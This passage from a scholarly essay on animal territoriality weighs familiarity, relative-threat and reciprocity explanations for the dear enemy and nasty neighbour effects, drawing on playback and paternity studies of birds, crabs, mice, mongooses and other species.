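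The effect disappears only if neighbours are better placed than strangers to mate with the owner's partner. Suppose defence lowers a stranger's chance of doing so from 0.05 to 0.03. At a value of 8, this adds 0.16 to the stranger's 1.5, and the total of 1.66 is close to the neighbour's 1.6. If the stranger had the neighbour's chances, the addition would be 1.6 and the total 3.1. It is plausible that neighbours are better placed, because they live next door and can watch for an opening, and Moser-Purdy and colleagues say that neighbours often father young outside their own pair. Their explanation depends on this difference between neighbours and strangers, which a playback experiment can't measure.

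In a 2005 study that Christensen and Radford describe, Hyman found that Carolina wrens showed the dear enemy effect in spring, when they had held their territories for several months. In autumn, after an influx of new birds, they responded alike to neighbours and strangers. This is weaker evidence for relative threat than the song sparrow result, because familiarity predicts the same pattern. New arrivals may well be more likely to fight over land, but owners also haven't had time to get to know them.

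### Crowded and uncrowded populations

Crowding could raise the threat from neighbours, because they are closer and have less land of their own. In *Habitat Use, Territoriality, and Parental Behavior of Orange-Crowned Warblers (Oreothlypis celata)*, Yoon (2010) compared two populations of this small North American songbird. The population near Fairbanks, Alaska, had 0.48 territories per hectare, often with unoccupied land between them. The population on Santa Catalina Island, off southern California, had 4.40 per hectare, with little or no space between them.

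Yoon tested 27 territorial males in each population by placing a loudspeaker and a stuffed male warbler near the centre of each male's territory. Each male heard five minutes of a neighbour's song and five minutes of a stranger's, in either order and at least a day apart. Yoon scored aggression by combining six measures, including the number of flights near the stuffed bird and the time spent close to it.

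Alaskan males were more aggressive towards strangers (p = 0.002), but Californian males were more aggressive towards neighbours (p = 0.001). Across all 54 birds, the responses to neighbours and strangers were almost identical (p = 0.90), so a researcher who looked only at the pooled data would have concluded that the species doesn't discriminate between them.

Familiarity predicts the opposite pattern. About 75% of Californian males survive each year, compared with about 40% of Alaskan males. If two neighbours' chances of survival are independent, both will be alive a year later about 56% of the time in California and 16% in Alaska. If survivors return to the same places, Californian neighbours should therefore know each other better on average, but they got the harsher response.

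This result calls for caution because Yoon tested 54 males in only two places, which differ in much more than density. The Californian birds belong to a different subspecies, had less food and bred over 100 to 120 days, compared with 50 to 60 in Alaska. Pairs in California also bred less in step with each other, so a male whose mate was already incubating could look for matings elsewhere while his neighbour's mate was still fertile. The hostility towards neighbours might therefore have been about land, food or paternity. All three count as threats, but only the first two follow directly from crowding.

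Yoon also played the songs from the centre of the territory, so the results may not apply to neighbours that stay on their own side. Some of the "strangers" may also have been partly familiar to the subjects, like the more distant males that Briefer and colleagues tested as a separate category in skylarks. Yoon took strangers' songs from males more than two territories away. At 4.40 territories per hectare, the average territory can be no larger than a square with sides of about 48 metres, so a stranger in California could have been singing only about 150 metres from the subject. Partial familiarity could have hidden a dear enemy effect in California, but it wouldn't by itself make the owners more aggressive towards neighbours.

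Californian males also responded more strongly to strangers than Alaskan males did. Yoon caught many males without territories on the Californian island but hardly any in Alaska, and so suspects that these floaters were more common on the island. Crowding may therefore have increased the threat from both neighbours and strangers. The relative-threat explanation predicts that owners will be harsher towards neighbours only if the threat from neighbours increased more than the threat from strangers, and Yoon did not measure either threat separately.

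Experiments within a single population avoid the differences between Alaska and California. Pratt and McLain ran one in 2006 with sand fiddler crabs, small shore crabs whose males defend burrows. According to Christensen and Radford, the dear enemy effect became much weaker as neighbouring burrows got closer together. Yoon describes the same experiment in terms of scarcity, saying that residents had more contests with each other when the experimenters made fewer burrows available. In the rule, closeness would mainly raise a neighbour's chance of taking something, while scarcity would raise the value of what it could take. Either change makes defence against neighbours more worthwhile, so the result supports relative threat on both descriptions. Because the experimenters created the change themselves, the experiment is better evidence about crowding than the warbler comparison.

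### Measuring threat separately from the response

Researchers often infer the threat from the response it is supposed to explain. Christensen and Radford, for example, write that neighbours and strangers "presumably" posed an equivalent threat to Carolina wrens in autumn, citing the wrens' equal response to both as evidence. If the wrens had attacked neighbours harder, the same reasoning would have implied that neighbours were the greater threat. Because the relative-threat explanation can fit any result when threat is inferred this way, such results don't test it.

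The meaning of "threat" also varies. Temeles wrote of an owner's potential gains and losses. Christensen and Radford add that neighbours may be less threatening because they live at a known border, while strangers may turn up anywhere at any time. *Vocal Complexity Constrains the Dear Enemy Effect*, a 2026 study of two species of tit, concludes that most evidence supports the threat hypothesis because uncertainty about strangers leads to stronger defence. But familiarity reduces uncertainty about an opponent, so evidence of this sort fits both explanations, which barely differ if "threat" includes not knowing what an intruder will do.

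Some recent evidence favours familiarity even when researchers consider both explanations. *Familiarity mediated by body size predicts intraspecific aggression in farming damselfishes*, published in 2025, reports an effect of familiarity in fish that tend patches of algae for food. Residents in the 2015 cichlid experiment also displayed more at strangers, although strangers had no obvious reason to want the resident's territory more than neighbours did. A defender of the relative-threat explanation could answer that unfamiliar males are usually more dangerous in the wild, and that selection has favoured fish that treat unfamiliarity as a warning sign. If so, owners are following a rule of thumb and can misjudge the threat from a particular intruder.

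The response to playback is a poor measure of threat for practical reasons too. Yoon noticed that male warblers guarding fertile females often fought intensely with neighbouring males but mostly ignored playback. A male that stays beside his mate may be defending against the loss he faces, but an experimenter watching the loudspeaker would record a weak response. If song sparrows behave the same way, some of the change that Moser-Purdy and colleagues observed could have occurred because males stayed close to their mates whichever song was playing.

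To measure threat independently of owners' responses, a researcher could record over several seasons how often neighbours and strangers took over territories, moved boundaries or ate the owner's food, and use genetic tests to find out who fathered the young. The researcher would then rank the intruders by the losses they caused, before running playbacks to see whether the owners' responses followed the ranking. Schradin and Schneider's *The nasty neighbour in the striped mouse (Rhabdomys pumilio) steals paternity* includes genetic evidence of this kind about losses to neighbours.

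Green woodhoopoes, which show the dear enemy effect in their responses to playback of other groups' choruses, are a partial example. Christensen and Radford report that when a neighbouring group wins a conflict, it forages and inspects roosting holes for a while, then goes home, and the boundary doesn't change permanently. Strangers have sometimes taken territories permanently. These records of losses are separate from the playback responses, and they are consistent with the stronger response to strangers.

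However, the records come from different places. The playbacks and the observations of stable boundaries are from South Africa, where territories lie in a line along rivers and a group has only one neighbour at each end. The reports of permanent takeovers come from earlier work by Ligon and Ligon, which Christensen and Radford also cite for groups in Kenya, where several neighbours can surround a territory. Christensen and Radford suggest that Kenyan woodhoopoes might even show the nasty neighbour effect. If they did, and strangers were still the ones taking whole territories, the relative-threat explanation would hold only if the more numerous neighbours caused greater losses in total.

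Even a complete record of losses would let researchers estimate p1 but not p0, because owners normally defend their territories and the recorded losses are those that happen despite defence. In the worked example, a stranger takes the territory only one time in 20 when the owner defends it, and someone who looked at that figure alone might conclude that strangers are harmless. To estimate p0, researchers would have to prevent some owners from defending, for instance by removing them for a few hours, and record which animals moved in and what they took.

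## The reciprocity explanation: neighbours hold back because the other does

A territory owner that stops challenging its neighbour saves time and energy, but it also gives the neighbour a chance to take land without a fight. According to the reciprocity explanation, each owner limits this risk by holding back only as long as its neighbour does and answering a trespass with more aggression. A trespasser then loses more from the renewed hostility than it gains from the trespass. Trivers proposed the general idea in 1971 and called it reciprocal altruism, in which unrelated animals help each other because each can expect the other to return the favour.

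Reciprocity requires more of the animals than the familiarity and relative-threat explanations do, because an owner has to recognise each neighbour, notice what it has done and adjust its own behaviour to match. Researchers can test for this by making it seem that one neighbour has trespassed. The owner should then become more aggressive towards that neighbour but not towards the others.

### The boundary as a repeated game

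Biologists usually describe the relationship between neighbours as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. An owner cooperates by staying on its own side of the boundary and leaving the neighbour alone. It defects by trespassing to take land or food or to mate with the neighbour's partner. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of R. If both trespass and fight, each gets P. If only one trespasses, it gets T and the other gets S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S, and common values are 5, 3, 1 and 0.

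In a single meeting, an owner does better by trespassing, whatever its neighbour does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the neighbour holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the neighbour trespasses. The neighbour is in the same position, so both trespass and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

The prospect of meeting again can change this. Let w be the continuation probability, the chance that the same two animals will meet again after the present encounter. Suppose the neighbour holds back until the owner trespasses once, and is then hostile for good. An owner that always holds back can expect a total of

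R + wR + w²R + … = R/(1 − w)

An owner that trespasses now gets T once and can do no better than P at every later meeting, so it can expect

T + wP/(1 − w)

Restraint pays at least as well when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − w and rearranging gives

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/4, or 1/2. The average number of meetings, counting the present one, is 1/(1 − w), so the two animals must meet at least twice on average.

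Permanent hostility is a harsh rule, because one mistake ends the peace for good. Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy for the repeated game, is more forgiving. An animal that follows it holds back at the first meeting and afterwards does whatever the other did last time. But an opponent can exploit this forgiveness by trespassing, holding back for one meeting while the neighbour retaliates, and then trespassing again. Its payoffs alternate between T and S, and their expected total is

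(T + wS)/(1 − w²)

Steady restraint is worth R/(1 − w), which equals R(1 + w)/(1 − w²). It therefore pays at least as well as alternating when R(1 + w) ≥ T + wS, or

w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S)

With the same payoffs, this threshold is 2/3, or three meetings on average. Trespassing at every meeting gains nothing over keeping the peace once w reaches 1/2, so the higher value, 2/3, is the threshold for tit-for-tat. No other pattern of trespassing needs a separate check, because tit-for-tat depends only on the previous move. The formula shows why many versions of the game require 2R > T + S. Without that condition, the threshold would be 1 or more, and two neighbours could do at least as well by taking turns to trespass as by keeping the peace.

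Neighbours that meet several times a day for weeks should have a w far above either threshold. But a round of the game has to be long enough for the neighbour to notice a trespass and respond. If an owner could feed next door for a week before its neighbour noticed, a nine-week season would contain only about nine rounds, and w would be about 0.89. That is still high enough, but the assumption that w stays constant is doubtful. Fewer meetings remain as the season ends, and a trespass at the last one brings no retaliation. Restraint should therefore weaken late in the season unless the same animals are likely to be neighbours again next year. This might help explain why skylarks stopped favouring their neighbours at the end of the breeding season.

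Some trespasses also go unnoticed. If a neighbour that would turn permanently hostile notices each trespass with probability d, restraint pays when

wd(R − P) ≥ (1 − w)(T − R)

With the example payoffs, d must be at least (1 − w)/w. The neighbour needs to notice only one trespass in nine when w is 0.9, but two in three when w is 0.6. So frequent dealings can keep neighbours holding back even when much of the cheating goes unnoticed, which could be important in birds that mate with their neighbours' partners out of sight.

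### Whether owners are tempted to trespass

Territorial boundaries don't obviously produce these payoffs, but Godard (1993), in *Tit for tat among neighboring hooded warblers*, argued that most of the ordering is plausible. Mutual restraint beats mutual trespass (R > P) if fights use energy or risk injury. Fighting back beats passivity (P > S) because an owner that never resists could lose its mate or its territory.

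The inequality T > R is harder to establish. It requires that an owner could gain by expanding unopposed into its neighbour's land. New neighbours fight hard over boundaries, which suggests that each gives something up by accepting a boundary. Godard had also found a few male hooded warblers with two mates, typically on very large territories, so a male that expanded unopposed might attract a second mate. But two-mate males are rare, and Godard acknowledged that nobody had yet confirmed T > R quantitatively for any territorial animal.

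The boundary might instead lie where extra land stops being worth the trouble of holding it. T would then be less than R, and each owner would stay on its own land whatever its neighbour did. Biologists call this by-product mutualism, because each animal benefits the other by doing what is best for itself. It is stable without retaliation. Removing owners for a few hours would show how much they lose without defence, and would also help to measure T. If the neighbours ignored the empty land, they probably weren't giving up much by respecting the boundary.

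### Faking a trespass

Godard's experiment was the first to test for retaliation between territorial neighbours. It used 12 male hooded warblers, small migratory songbirds, in a North Carolina forest in 1990. Godard first played a neighbour's songs about 10 metres inside the male's side of their shared boundary to measure his usual response. Godard then simulated two deep intrusions by playing either the same neighbour's songs or a stranger's from at least 50 metres inside the territory, which was typically 100 to 150 metres across. At least 45 minutes later, Godard played the neighbour's songs at the boundary again. Every male was tested with both kinds of intruder, 8 to 10 days apart and with a different neighbour each time.

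Godard analysed the results from ten males. After an intrusion by the neighbour, all seven measures of aggression towards that neighbour at the boundary increased. For example, the males approached sooner, came closer and made more flights. After an intrusion by a stranger, only three measures increased, and by much less. The difference between treatments was clear despite the small sample (p < 0.001). General excitement is unlikely to explain this, because the males had responded about equally to neighbours and strangers during the intrusions.

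However, males in the neighbour treatment heard that neighbour's songs four times in a session, while those in the stranger treatment heard them only twice. The repetition might have made males more sensitive to the songs, regardless of where they were played. I doubt that this explains the result, because repetition would more likely dull their response, but Godard could have ruled it out by playing the neighbour's songs all four times at the boundary.

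In a doctoral thesis, *The Evolution and Maintenance of Cooperation in Natural and Artificial Populations*, Olendorf (2001) adapted the design for red-winged blackbirds nesting around experimental ponds in Michigan. Olendorf caught the neighbour before each trial and kept him in a covered cage in a nearby building so he couldn't interfere. The first and last playbacks came from the neighbour's side of the boundary, and the simulated intrusion came from about 10 metres inside the subject's territory. For the intrusion, six males heard a recording of their neighbour and six heard one of a stranger.

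The males that had heard their neighbour seem to intrude were afterwards much more aggressive to his song when a loudspeaker played it at the boundary (p < 0.001). The next day they were also more aggressive towards the neighbour himself than males in the stranger treatment were (p < 0.01), although he had been in a cage during the supposed intrusion.

The stranger treatment was a weaker control for the blackbirds than for the warblers. The blackbirds hardly reacted to a stranger's song inside their territories, so the comparison can't rule out that males in the neighbour treatment were still agitated 45 minutes later. Agitation seems less likely to explain their behaviour the next day. Olendorf suggests that the males ignored strangers because strangers posed little danger. He often saw males that had no territory of their own inside other males' territories. The owners seldom bothered them,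 and no new territories appeared once the birds had settled.

The blackbirds' behaviour the next day also fits tit-for-tat poorly, because that strategy calls for peace as soon as the other side holds back. In *Male red-winged blackbirds distrust unreliable and sexually attractive neighbours*, Olendorf, Getty and colleagues (2004) describe the dear enemy relation as a truce that follows a fight over the border. A broken truce could well take more than a day to restore, and Olendorf proposes that neighbours may have to rebuild it in small steps after a trespass. The warblers may have been quicker to forgive. Godard noticed no increase in fighting between neighbours in the days after an intrusion but did not measure it.

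Hooded warblers migrate, but neighbours that live side by side all year might be even more forgiving, since each has more to lose from a lasting quarrel. *Good neighbour, bad neighbour* (2009) tested this in song sparrows that keep their territories year-round, and found that males still reacted to a trespass. After a faked intrusion by one neighbour, they responded more strongly to his song than to that of a second neighbour who had not intruded, with each song heard at the boundary shared with that neighbour.

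Comparing two neighbours in this way is a good test of whether males keep track of individuals, because a male that had become more hostile to all his neighbours would have responded equally to both. Long acquaintance does not always reduce aggression in this species. In *Good tutors are not dear enemies in song sparrows*, males responded more aggressively to the songs of the older males from which they had learned to sing than to strangers' songs.

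### Retaliation or a response to greater threat

All these results have another interpretation. When an owner hears a neighbour deep inside the owner's territory, it has a sign that the neighbour wants more territory. The owner may therefore judge the neighbour to be more dangerous than before and defend itself accordingly, without intending to punish it. Godard raises this possibility in terms of the war of attrition, in which the owner reassesses how motivated its neighbour is and becomes willing to fight for longer.

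The song sparrow researchers themselves favour a version of the relative-threat explanation. *Good neighbour, bad neighbour* suggests that an intrusion mainly increases the owner's perceived risk that the neighbour will father young in his nest. *Extra-Pair Mating and Evolution of Cooperative Neighbourhoods* cites a mainland population of song sparrows in which neighbours fathered 95% of the young not sired by the female's own partner, and an island population in which they fathered 88%. A trespass could be evidence that both the chance and the size of a loss have increased, in which case the relative-threat explanation predicts a stronger defence.

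A follow-up experiment makes the ambiguity clearer. In *Indirect reciprocity*, Akçay, Reed and colleagues (2010) fitted ten male song sparrows in Seattle with radio transmitters. They made one of each subject's neighbours seem to trespass on another by playing the trespasser's songs from about 20 metres inside the victim's territory, within the subject's earshot. Half an hour later, they began playing both neighbours' songs to the subject, 15 minutes apart and each from that neighbour's own boundary. Half the subjects heard the victim first.

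Eight of the ten males approached the trespasser's song, and three approached the victim's. The average time to approach was 44 seconds for the trespasser and 93 for the victim, counting males that never approached as having taken 120. They were also more aggressive overall towards the trespasser (p = 0.004). Males that had gone closer to the victim's boundary during the faked trespass later responded more strongly to the trespasser but not to the victim. This suggests that they had followed the faked trespass and could tell the trespasser from the victim.

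Akçay and colleagues interpret this as indirect reciprocity, in which an animal treats others according to how they have behaved towards third parties. If trespassers face hostility from everyone who overhears them, trespassing is less worthwhile and the peace is easier to maintain. But the subject had lost nothing, and the neighbour had not broken a truce with it. It had only learned that the neighbour was willing to cross boundaries, which is a good reason to watch that neighbour more closely. I think the experiment fits the relative-threat explanation at least as well as it fits reciprocity.

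Part of Olendorf's thesis supports the same conclusion. Genetic tests showed that 36% of 252 nestlings had a father other than the territory owner. Males were more aggressive towards neighbours that had fathered young in their nests, which looks like retaliation for cheating, but also towards neighbours that had fathered many young with other males' partners across the population. Such matings are hard to observe, so Olendorf concludes that males probably respond to a neighbour's attractiveness to females rather than detecting the cheating directly. If so, an attractive male would face hostility even if he had never mated with another male's partner.

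The two interpretations are compatible to some extent, as Godard points out. The calculation of when restraint is worthwhile includes how the neighbour responds to a trespass, but not why. An owner that defends itself harder because it feels threatened still makes trespassing less worthwhile, and could keep its neighbour at home without any disposition to punish. The experiments don't establish whether owners respond to the trespass itself or to the danger it reveals.

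To separate these explanations, researchers could make a neighbour more threatening without any trespass, perhaps by removing his mate for a day so that he has more reason to seek matings next door. If the owner became as aggressive as it does after a trespass, a judgement of threat would be enough to explain both responses. Researchers could also fake a trespass when the neighbour had little to gain, such as after the owner's mate had finished laying and the boundaries were settled. An owner that retaliates should still respond, whereas one that responds only to threat should respond less.

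The form of the response might also help distinguish retaliation from a reaction to threat. In literal tit-for-tat, an owner answers a trespass with a trespass, while an owner that merely feels threatened should guard its own land. Godard placed the loudspeaker on the subject's side of the boundary, so the warblers could approach it without leaving their own territories. Olendorf placed his on the neighbour's side during the boundary playbacks, and he reports that males often perched on top of the speaker after a neighbour's intrusion. If they did so in those playbacks, they were trespassing. This would be closer to retaliation in kind, although an owner might also cross a boundary to drive a dangerous neighbour farther away.

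### Withdrawing help at the nest

Reciprocity can also be tested through cooperation against predators. Male red-winged blackbirds often join their neighbours in attacking a predator that comes near a nest. A male that stops helping a neighbour doesn't protect himself against that neighbour, so it is hard to explain why he stops as a response to the neighbour's threat.

Olendorf, Getty and Scribner (2004), in *Cooperative nest defence in red-winged blackbirds*, report that males defended nests less after a neighbour appeared to shirk. Olendorf's thesis describes the procedure. He placed a stuffed crow, a nest predator, on the boundary between two males' territories, recorded how strongly each male attacked it, and then caught one of them. For six pairs, he kept the captured male in a covered cage and played that male's song from well inside its territory while showing the crow again, so that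 the male seemed present but unwilling to help. For six control pairs, he released the captured male before showing the crow again. The next day, he showed the crow a third time to both males in every pair.

Males whose neighbour had seemed to shirk defended less during the faked refusal and on the following day, while control males defended more than they had at first. Defence changed differently in the two groups over the three presentations (p < 0.05). The captured males defended about as strongly on the last day as at the start, so the subjects weren't responding to a real drop in their neighbours' efforts.

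The thesis gives the same test statistic, 6.084, for both the key comparison on the day after the faked refusal and the blackbirds' response at the boundary after a faked trespass. One of these may be a copying error, so I trust the direction of the results more than the exact figures.

Attacking a crow alone is more dangerous than attacking it with help, which might explain why the males held back during the faked refusal. Olendorf replies that this can't explain why they still held back the following day, when the neighbour was back and defending normally, and concludes that only retaliation can. That conclusion is too strong, because a male that had been left to face a crow alone might expect it to happen again and be cautious from the start, especially as each presentation lasted only three minutes. The experiment shows that males adjust their help to what a neighbour did last time. The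 evidence for retaliation would be stronger if they also withheld help when attacking alone was no more dangerous than attacking together.

Olendorf and colleagues also tested two other explanations for the cooperation. Males were no more cooperative with closely related neighbours, and they did not defend neighbours' nests more strongly when they had fathered young there.

### Helping a neighbour to keep its territory

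An owner can have a reason to help its neighbour even if the neighbour never helps in return. Krebs pointed out that when a newcomer takes over a territory, the surrounding owners have to settle their boundaries again, which takes time and may involve fights. Getty argued in 1987 that this could lead neighbours to form defensive coalitions, in which an owner helps a familiar neighbour drive off an intruder to avoid renegotiating its own boundaries.

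The rule for when to defend a territory also applies to helping a neighbour defend its own. Suppose that dealing with a newcomer would harm an owner by N, that helping the neighbour would harm the owner by h, and that this help would reduce the neighbour's chance of losing its territory by q. Helping benefits the owner overall when qN > h.

An owner should therefore help when it is strong enough to fight the intruder with little loss to itself (small h) and when its neighbour would probably lose without help (large q). It also has more reason to help if the intruder would be a stronger neighbour than the present one, because N would be larger. If the intruder were weaker than the present neighbour, the owner might even gain by letting it in.

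Australian fiddler crabs seem to follow a rule of this kind. Backwell and Jennions reported in 2004 that males sometimes leave their own territories to help a neighbour fight an intruder. The intruder was usually smaller than the helper but larger than the neighbour.

This help against an intruder is by-product mutualism, because the helper gains from keeping its present neighbour even if that neighbour never helps in return. It requires no threat of retaliation, and the prospect of renegotiating the boundary once with a newcomer can be enough to make helping worthwhile. Reciprocity could still matter when the threatened owner has several neighbours, since each would benefit if the owner stayed but would prefer another to do the fighting.

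### A stake in the neighbour's nest

Matings between neighbours can reduce the temptation to trespass. In *Extra-Pair Mating and Evolution of Cooperative Neighbourhoods*, Eliassen and Jørgensen model pairs of birds that raise young together while the females also mate with males next door. Each male divides a fixed amount of effort between defending territory and caring for the young in his own nest. Neighbouring males share the food in proportion to how hard each defends, so extra defence by one takes food from the other's brood.

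If two neighbouring males each father only the young in their own nests, both would raise more young if they defended less and cared for their young more. But a male that defended harder than his neighbour would take a larger share of the food, so aggression spreads. If he has also fathered young in his neighbour's nest, some of the food he takes would otherwise have gone to his own offspring.

The payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma can illustrate this. If each payoff is the number of young that survive in an owner's nest, and each male fathers a share x of the young next door while losing the same share at home, his total is (1 − x) times his own nest's payoff plus x times his neighbour's. Mutual restraint still gives him 3, but trespassing against a peaceful neighbour now gives him 5(1 − x).

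If x is 0.2, T falls from 5 to 4 and S rises from 0 to 1. The continuation probability needed for restraint then falls from 1/2 to 1/3 against a neighbour who stays hostile once provoked, and from 2/3 to 1/2 against one who plays tit-for-tat. Once x reaches 0.4, a male gains nothing by trespassing against a peaceful neighbour, even if they will never meet again. In the model itself, males can vary their effort continuously, and aggression falls steadily as x rises. When x is 0.5, each male has an equal interest in both nests, so he does best by doing what is best for the two broods together.

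In a second version of the model, males divide their effort between caring for their own brood and guarding the whole neighbourhood against predators. A male that spends less time on his own nest harms a brood that is only partly his, while his guarding protects all his young, including those in other nests. When females mate with neighbours, males therefore guard more and care less for their own brood. Females still gain overall in short-lived species. In long-lived species, a male that has lost paternity does better to save his strength for another year, and the model predicts little mating outside the pair.

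These results depend on the generous assumptions that females fully control how much they mate with neighbours and that males know enough about it to adjust their care and aggression. Eliassen and Jørgensen leave out mate guarding, although males have a strong incentive to guard because a male loses heavily when his partner mates elsewhere. They also find that aggression is harder to reduce in larger neighbourhoods, because several neighbours can take the land that one male stops defending.

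The evidence from red-winged blackbirds is mixed. In 1997, Gray found that males in one population were more likely to help defend nests in which they had fathered young, which fits the model. In another population, Olendorf made 25 comparisons between a male that had young in a neighbouring nest and a randomly chosen neighbour at the same distance that had none there. He found no difference in how strongly they defended the nest. However, a fence kept most predators away from his ponds and nearly every nest succeeded, so males there may have had little to gain by favouring nests that held their own young.

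## Species that attack neighbours more than strangers

In Eliassen and Jørgensen's model, matings across a boundary make neighbouring males more peaceful. Striped mice, small rodents of southern Africa, seem to show the opposite pattern. Breeding males lose paternity of many young to neighbouring males and are more aggressive towards them than towards strangers.

### Striped mice and lost paternity

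A striped mouse group has one breeding male, up to four breeding females and often several grown offspring that have stayed in the group. Schradin and Schneider caught wild breeding males in a dry South African nature reserve and put them two at a time into a box about a metre long, with a partition between them. They gave each male seven sunflower seeds and five minutes to calm down. They then removed the partition and counted chases, fights and bites for 15 minutes, ending the trial early if the males bit.

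Fourteen males each took part in two tests during the breeding season, one with a neighbouring breeding male and one with a breeding male whose territory did not adjoin theirs. Six met the neighbour first and eight met the stranger first. On average, the males started 5.0 aggressive acts a minute against neighbours and 1.1 against strangers (p = 0.001).

The size of this difference is very uncertain. The average for neighbours has a standard error of 3.1, which for 14 males implies a standard deviation of about 11.6, so a few extremely aggressive males must have produced much of the average. Stopping trials early also distorts the rate per minute. A male that chases and bites in a trial stopped after 12 seconds scores 10 acts a minute, while one that chases twice in a 15-minute trial scores 0.13. The researchers stopped nine trials with neighbours and six with strangers, and trials with neighbours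 lasted an average of 412 seconds, compared with 611 for strangers.

The direction of the difference is much more certain, because none of the 14 males was more aggressive towards the stranger. This follows from the researchers' test, which ranks the differences between each male's two trials and gave a value of zero.

The box was also away from the territory, so the males had no boundary or nest to defend. This is unlikely to have caused the effect, because territory owners in other species tend to treat a neighbour like a stranger when they meet it away from its usual place, which would have made the two scores similar. But the experiment can't show how the males behave when they meet at their boundary. It also didn't test responses to floaters, since all the strangers were breeding males with their own territories.

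Schradin and Schneider predicted from the arena results that neighbours would be the main rivals for paternity, and tested this with DNA from 119 pups born in nine groups. Of the 101 pups they could use, the group's own breeding male had fathered 64%, neighbours 28% and unknown males 7%. A non-breeding male of the group had fathered the one remaining pup.

The 28% includes six pups fathered by roamers, solitary males whose large ranges overlap those of several females. A roamer is arguably closer to a floater than to a neighbour. Counting roamers with the unknown males makes the gap much smaller, with 22% for neighbours and 13% for the rest. But some of the unknown males may have been neighbours that the researchers never caught.

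Not all of these pups were a loss to the breeding male. Some young females bred in the season of their birth, and he fathered only 12.5% of their offspring, compared with about 80% of older females' offspring. Most of these young females lived with their own father, and they probably avoided mating with a male they had grown up with. He may even benefit when a daughter mates with a neighbour. Neighbours were almost his only competitors for matings with older females, which matter most to him. They fathered an average of 1.8 of the older females' pups per group, while unknown males fathered 0.1 (p = 0.01).

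This is good evidence for the relative-threat explanation, because the researchers measured the loss separately from the aggression it is supposed to explain. Two other results fit this explanation. None of 12 non-breeding males, which had little paternity to lose, was aggressive in the arena, compared with 21 of 27 breeding males. Breeding males were also far less aggressive outside the breeding season. But these are comparisons of averages, and the study doesn't report whether the males that had lost the most young to a particular neighbour attacked him hardest.

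Schradin and Schneider expect the nasty neighbour effect to become more common as neighbours father more of each other's young, while Eliassen and Jørgensen's model predicts that aggression will fall. Both could be right at different times. A male has reason to keep a neighbour away while the females in his group can still conceive, and to spare the neighbour's brood once he has fathered some of it himself. Female striped mice have two or three litters in a season of three to four months, so a neighbour soon has another chance to mate with them. Schradin and Schneider suggest testing their prediction in songbirds, since researchers have already measured paternity in many songbird species. Such a test would need to record whether the females were fertile when aggression was measured, because otherwise the result could favour either prediction by chance.

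### Banded mongooses and green woodhoopoes

The best-known case of the nasty neighbour effect is between groups of banded mongooses, small African carnivores that forage together and defend a shared territory. Müller and Manser (2007) tested them in *‘Nasty neighbours’ rather than ‘dear enemies’ in a social carnivore*. According to Live Science's *Scientists find mongooses are nasty to neighbors, friendly to strangers*, Müller and Manser scattered urine and droppings from neighbouring groups, strangers and the residents themselves in the centre and along the edges of seven territories in Uganda.

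More than twice as many mongooses gave worry calls at the scent of neighbours as at the scent of strangers. The calls drew other group members, who joined in. The mongooses also sniffed many more of the neighbours' samples, though sniffing is weaker evidence than calling, and neither is an attack.

The threat from neighbours is easier to establish. Christensen and Radford report that neighbouring mongoose groups compete for mates, fight to the death and may take over a territory. Furrer, Kyabulima and colleagues saw two cases of fatal fighting between groups while studying the same Ugandan population (*Location and group size influence decisions in simulated intergroup encounters*, 2011). Strangers are usually small parties of males or of females that have left their birth group, and the residents typically outnumber them. A party of four can't do much harm to a group of 20, whereas a neighbouring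 group may also have 20 members and stays nearby.

Furrer and colleagues also found that banded mongooses do not always respond more strongly to neighbours. They played six groups the screeching calls that mongooses give when they see a rival group. Each group heard calls from neighbours and from strangers, both in an area that only it used and in an area that it shared with neighbours. The groups' first movements did not differ detectably between neighbours' and strangers' calls (p = 0.55). Groups were more likely to approach the loudspeakers in the area that only they used, and when more of their adults were present.

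The researchers had predicted that banded mongooses would respond similarly to the screeching calls of neighbours and strangers, because earlier work had found nothing in these calls that identifies the group. Six groups are too few to rule out a small difference. Still, a researcher who had used only these playbacks could have concluded that banded mongooses treat neighbours and strangers alike, when the animals could not tell which they were hearing.

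Green woodhoopoes can tell from a chorus which group is calling. Radford (2005) investigated this in *Group-specific vocal signatures and neighbour–stranger discrimination in the cooperatively breeding green woodhoopoe*, and his playback experiments are the source of the dear enemy result for this species. Like banded mongooses, woodhoopoes often have disputes with neighbouring groups, and the two sides may call back and forth for up to 45 minutes.

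But a woodhoopoe group that wins such a dispute goes home afterwards. The recorded permanent takeovers were by strangers, though these records come from outside the playback population. The most obvious difference between the two species is therefore what neighbours can take. Living in groups evidently does not by itself make neighbours a worse enemy than strangers.

### Harriers, weaver ants and chimpanzees

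Animals that do not live in groups can also treat neighbours more harshly than strangers. In winter, female northern harriers, which are hawks, defend feeding territories. Temeles reported in 1990 that they responded most strongly to neighbouring females, less strongly to female floaters and least to male floaters. Müller and Manser attribute the difference to neighbours trying to take over land, whereas floaters only stole food. An owner that loses land to a neighbour may lose every vole caught there for the rest of the winter, which is a greater loss than one stolen meal. Unlike the mongooses, the harriers responded to real birds, and they mostly flew at neighbours rather than calling.

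The evidence on weaver ants is harder to interpret. Colonies of these tropical ants defend territories in the crowns of trees, presumably for the space and food there. Newey, Robson and Crozier reported in 2010 that weaver ants recognised a larger share of ants from neighbouring colonies as outsiders than of ants from farther away. Among the ants they recognised as outsiders, they were also more aggressive towards neighbours. The difference in recognition could produce a nasty neighbour effect even if the ants were equally hostile to every outsider they noticed, because an ant from a distant colony might escape attack if the residents don't recognise its smell as foreign. The difference in aggression suggests that recognition isn't the whole explanation. Christensen and Radford class neighbouring colonies as the greater threat, but they give no figures for what colonies lose to them.

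Furrer and colleagues list chimpanzees among the species in which encounters between groups have killed animals, and Christensen and Radford class them as a nasty neighbour species. The behavioural evidence for that classification is less clear. Researchers in Côte d'Ivoire played the long-distance calls of neighbours, strangers and familiar group members to three chimpanzee communities. The chimpanzees screamed in response to both neighbours and strangers, but mainly answered group members with calls of their own. The number of males in the listening party affected the vocal response to strangers but not to neighbours. Chimpanzees may consider their own strength before responding to an unknown caller and already know what to expect from a neighbour, though their vocal responses alone can't establish that.

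### Whether group living favours the reversal

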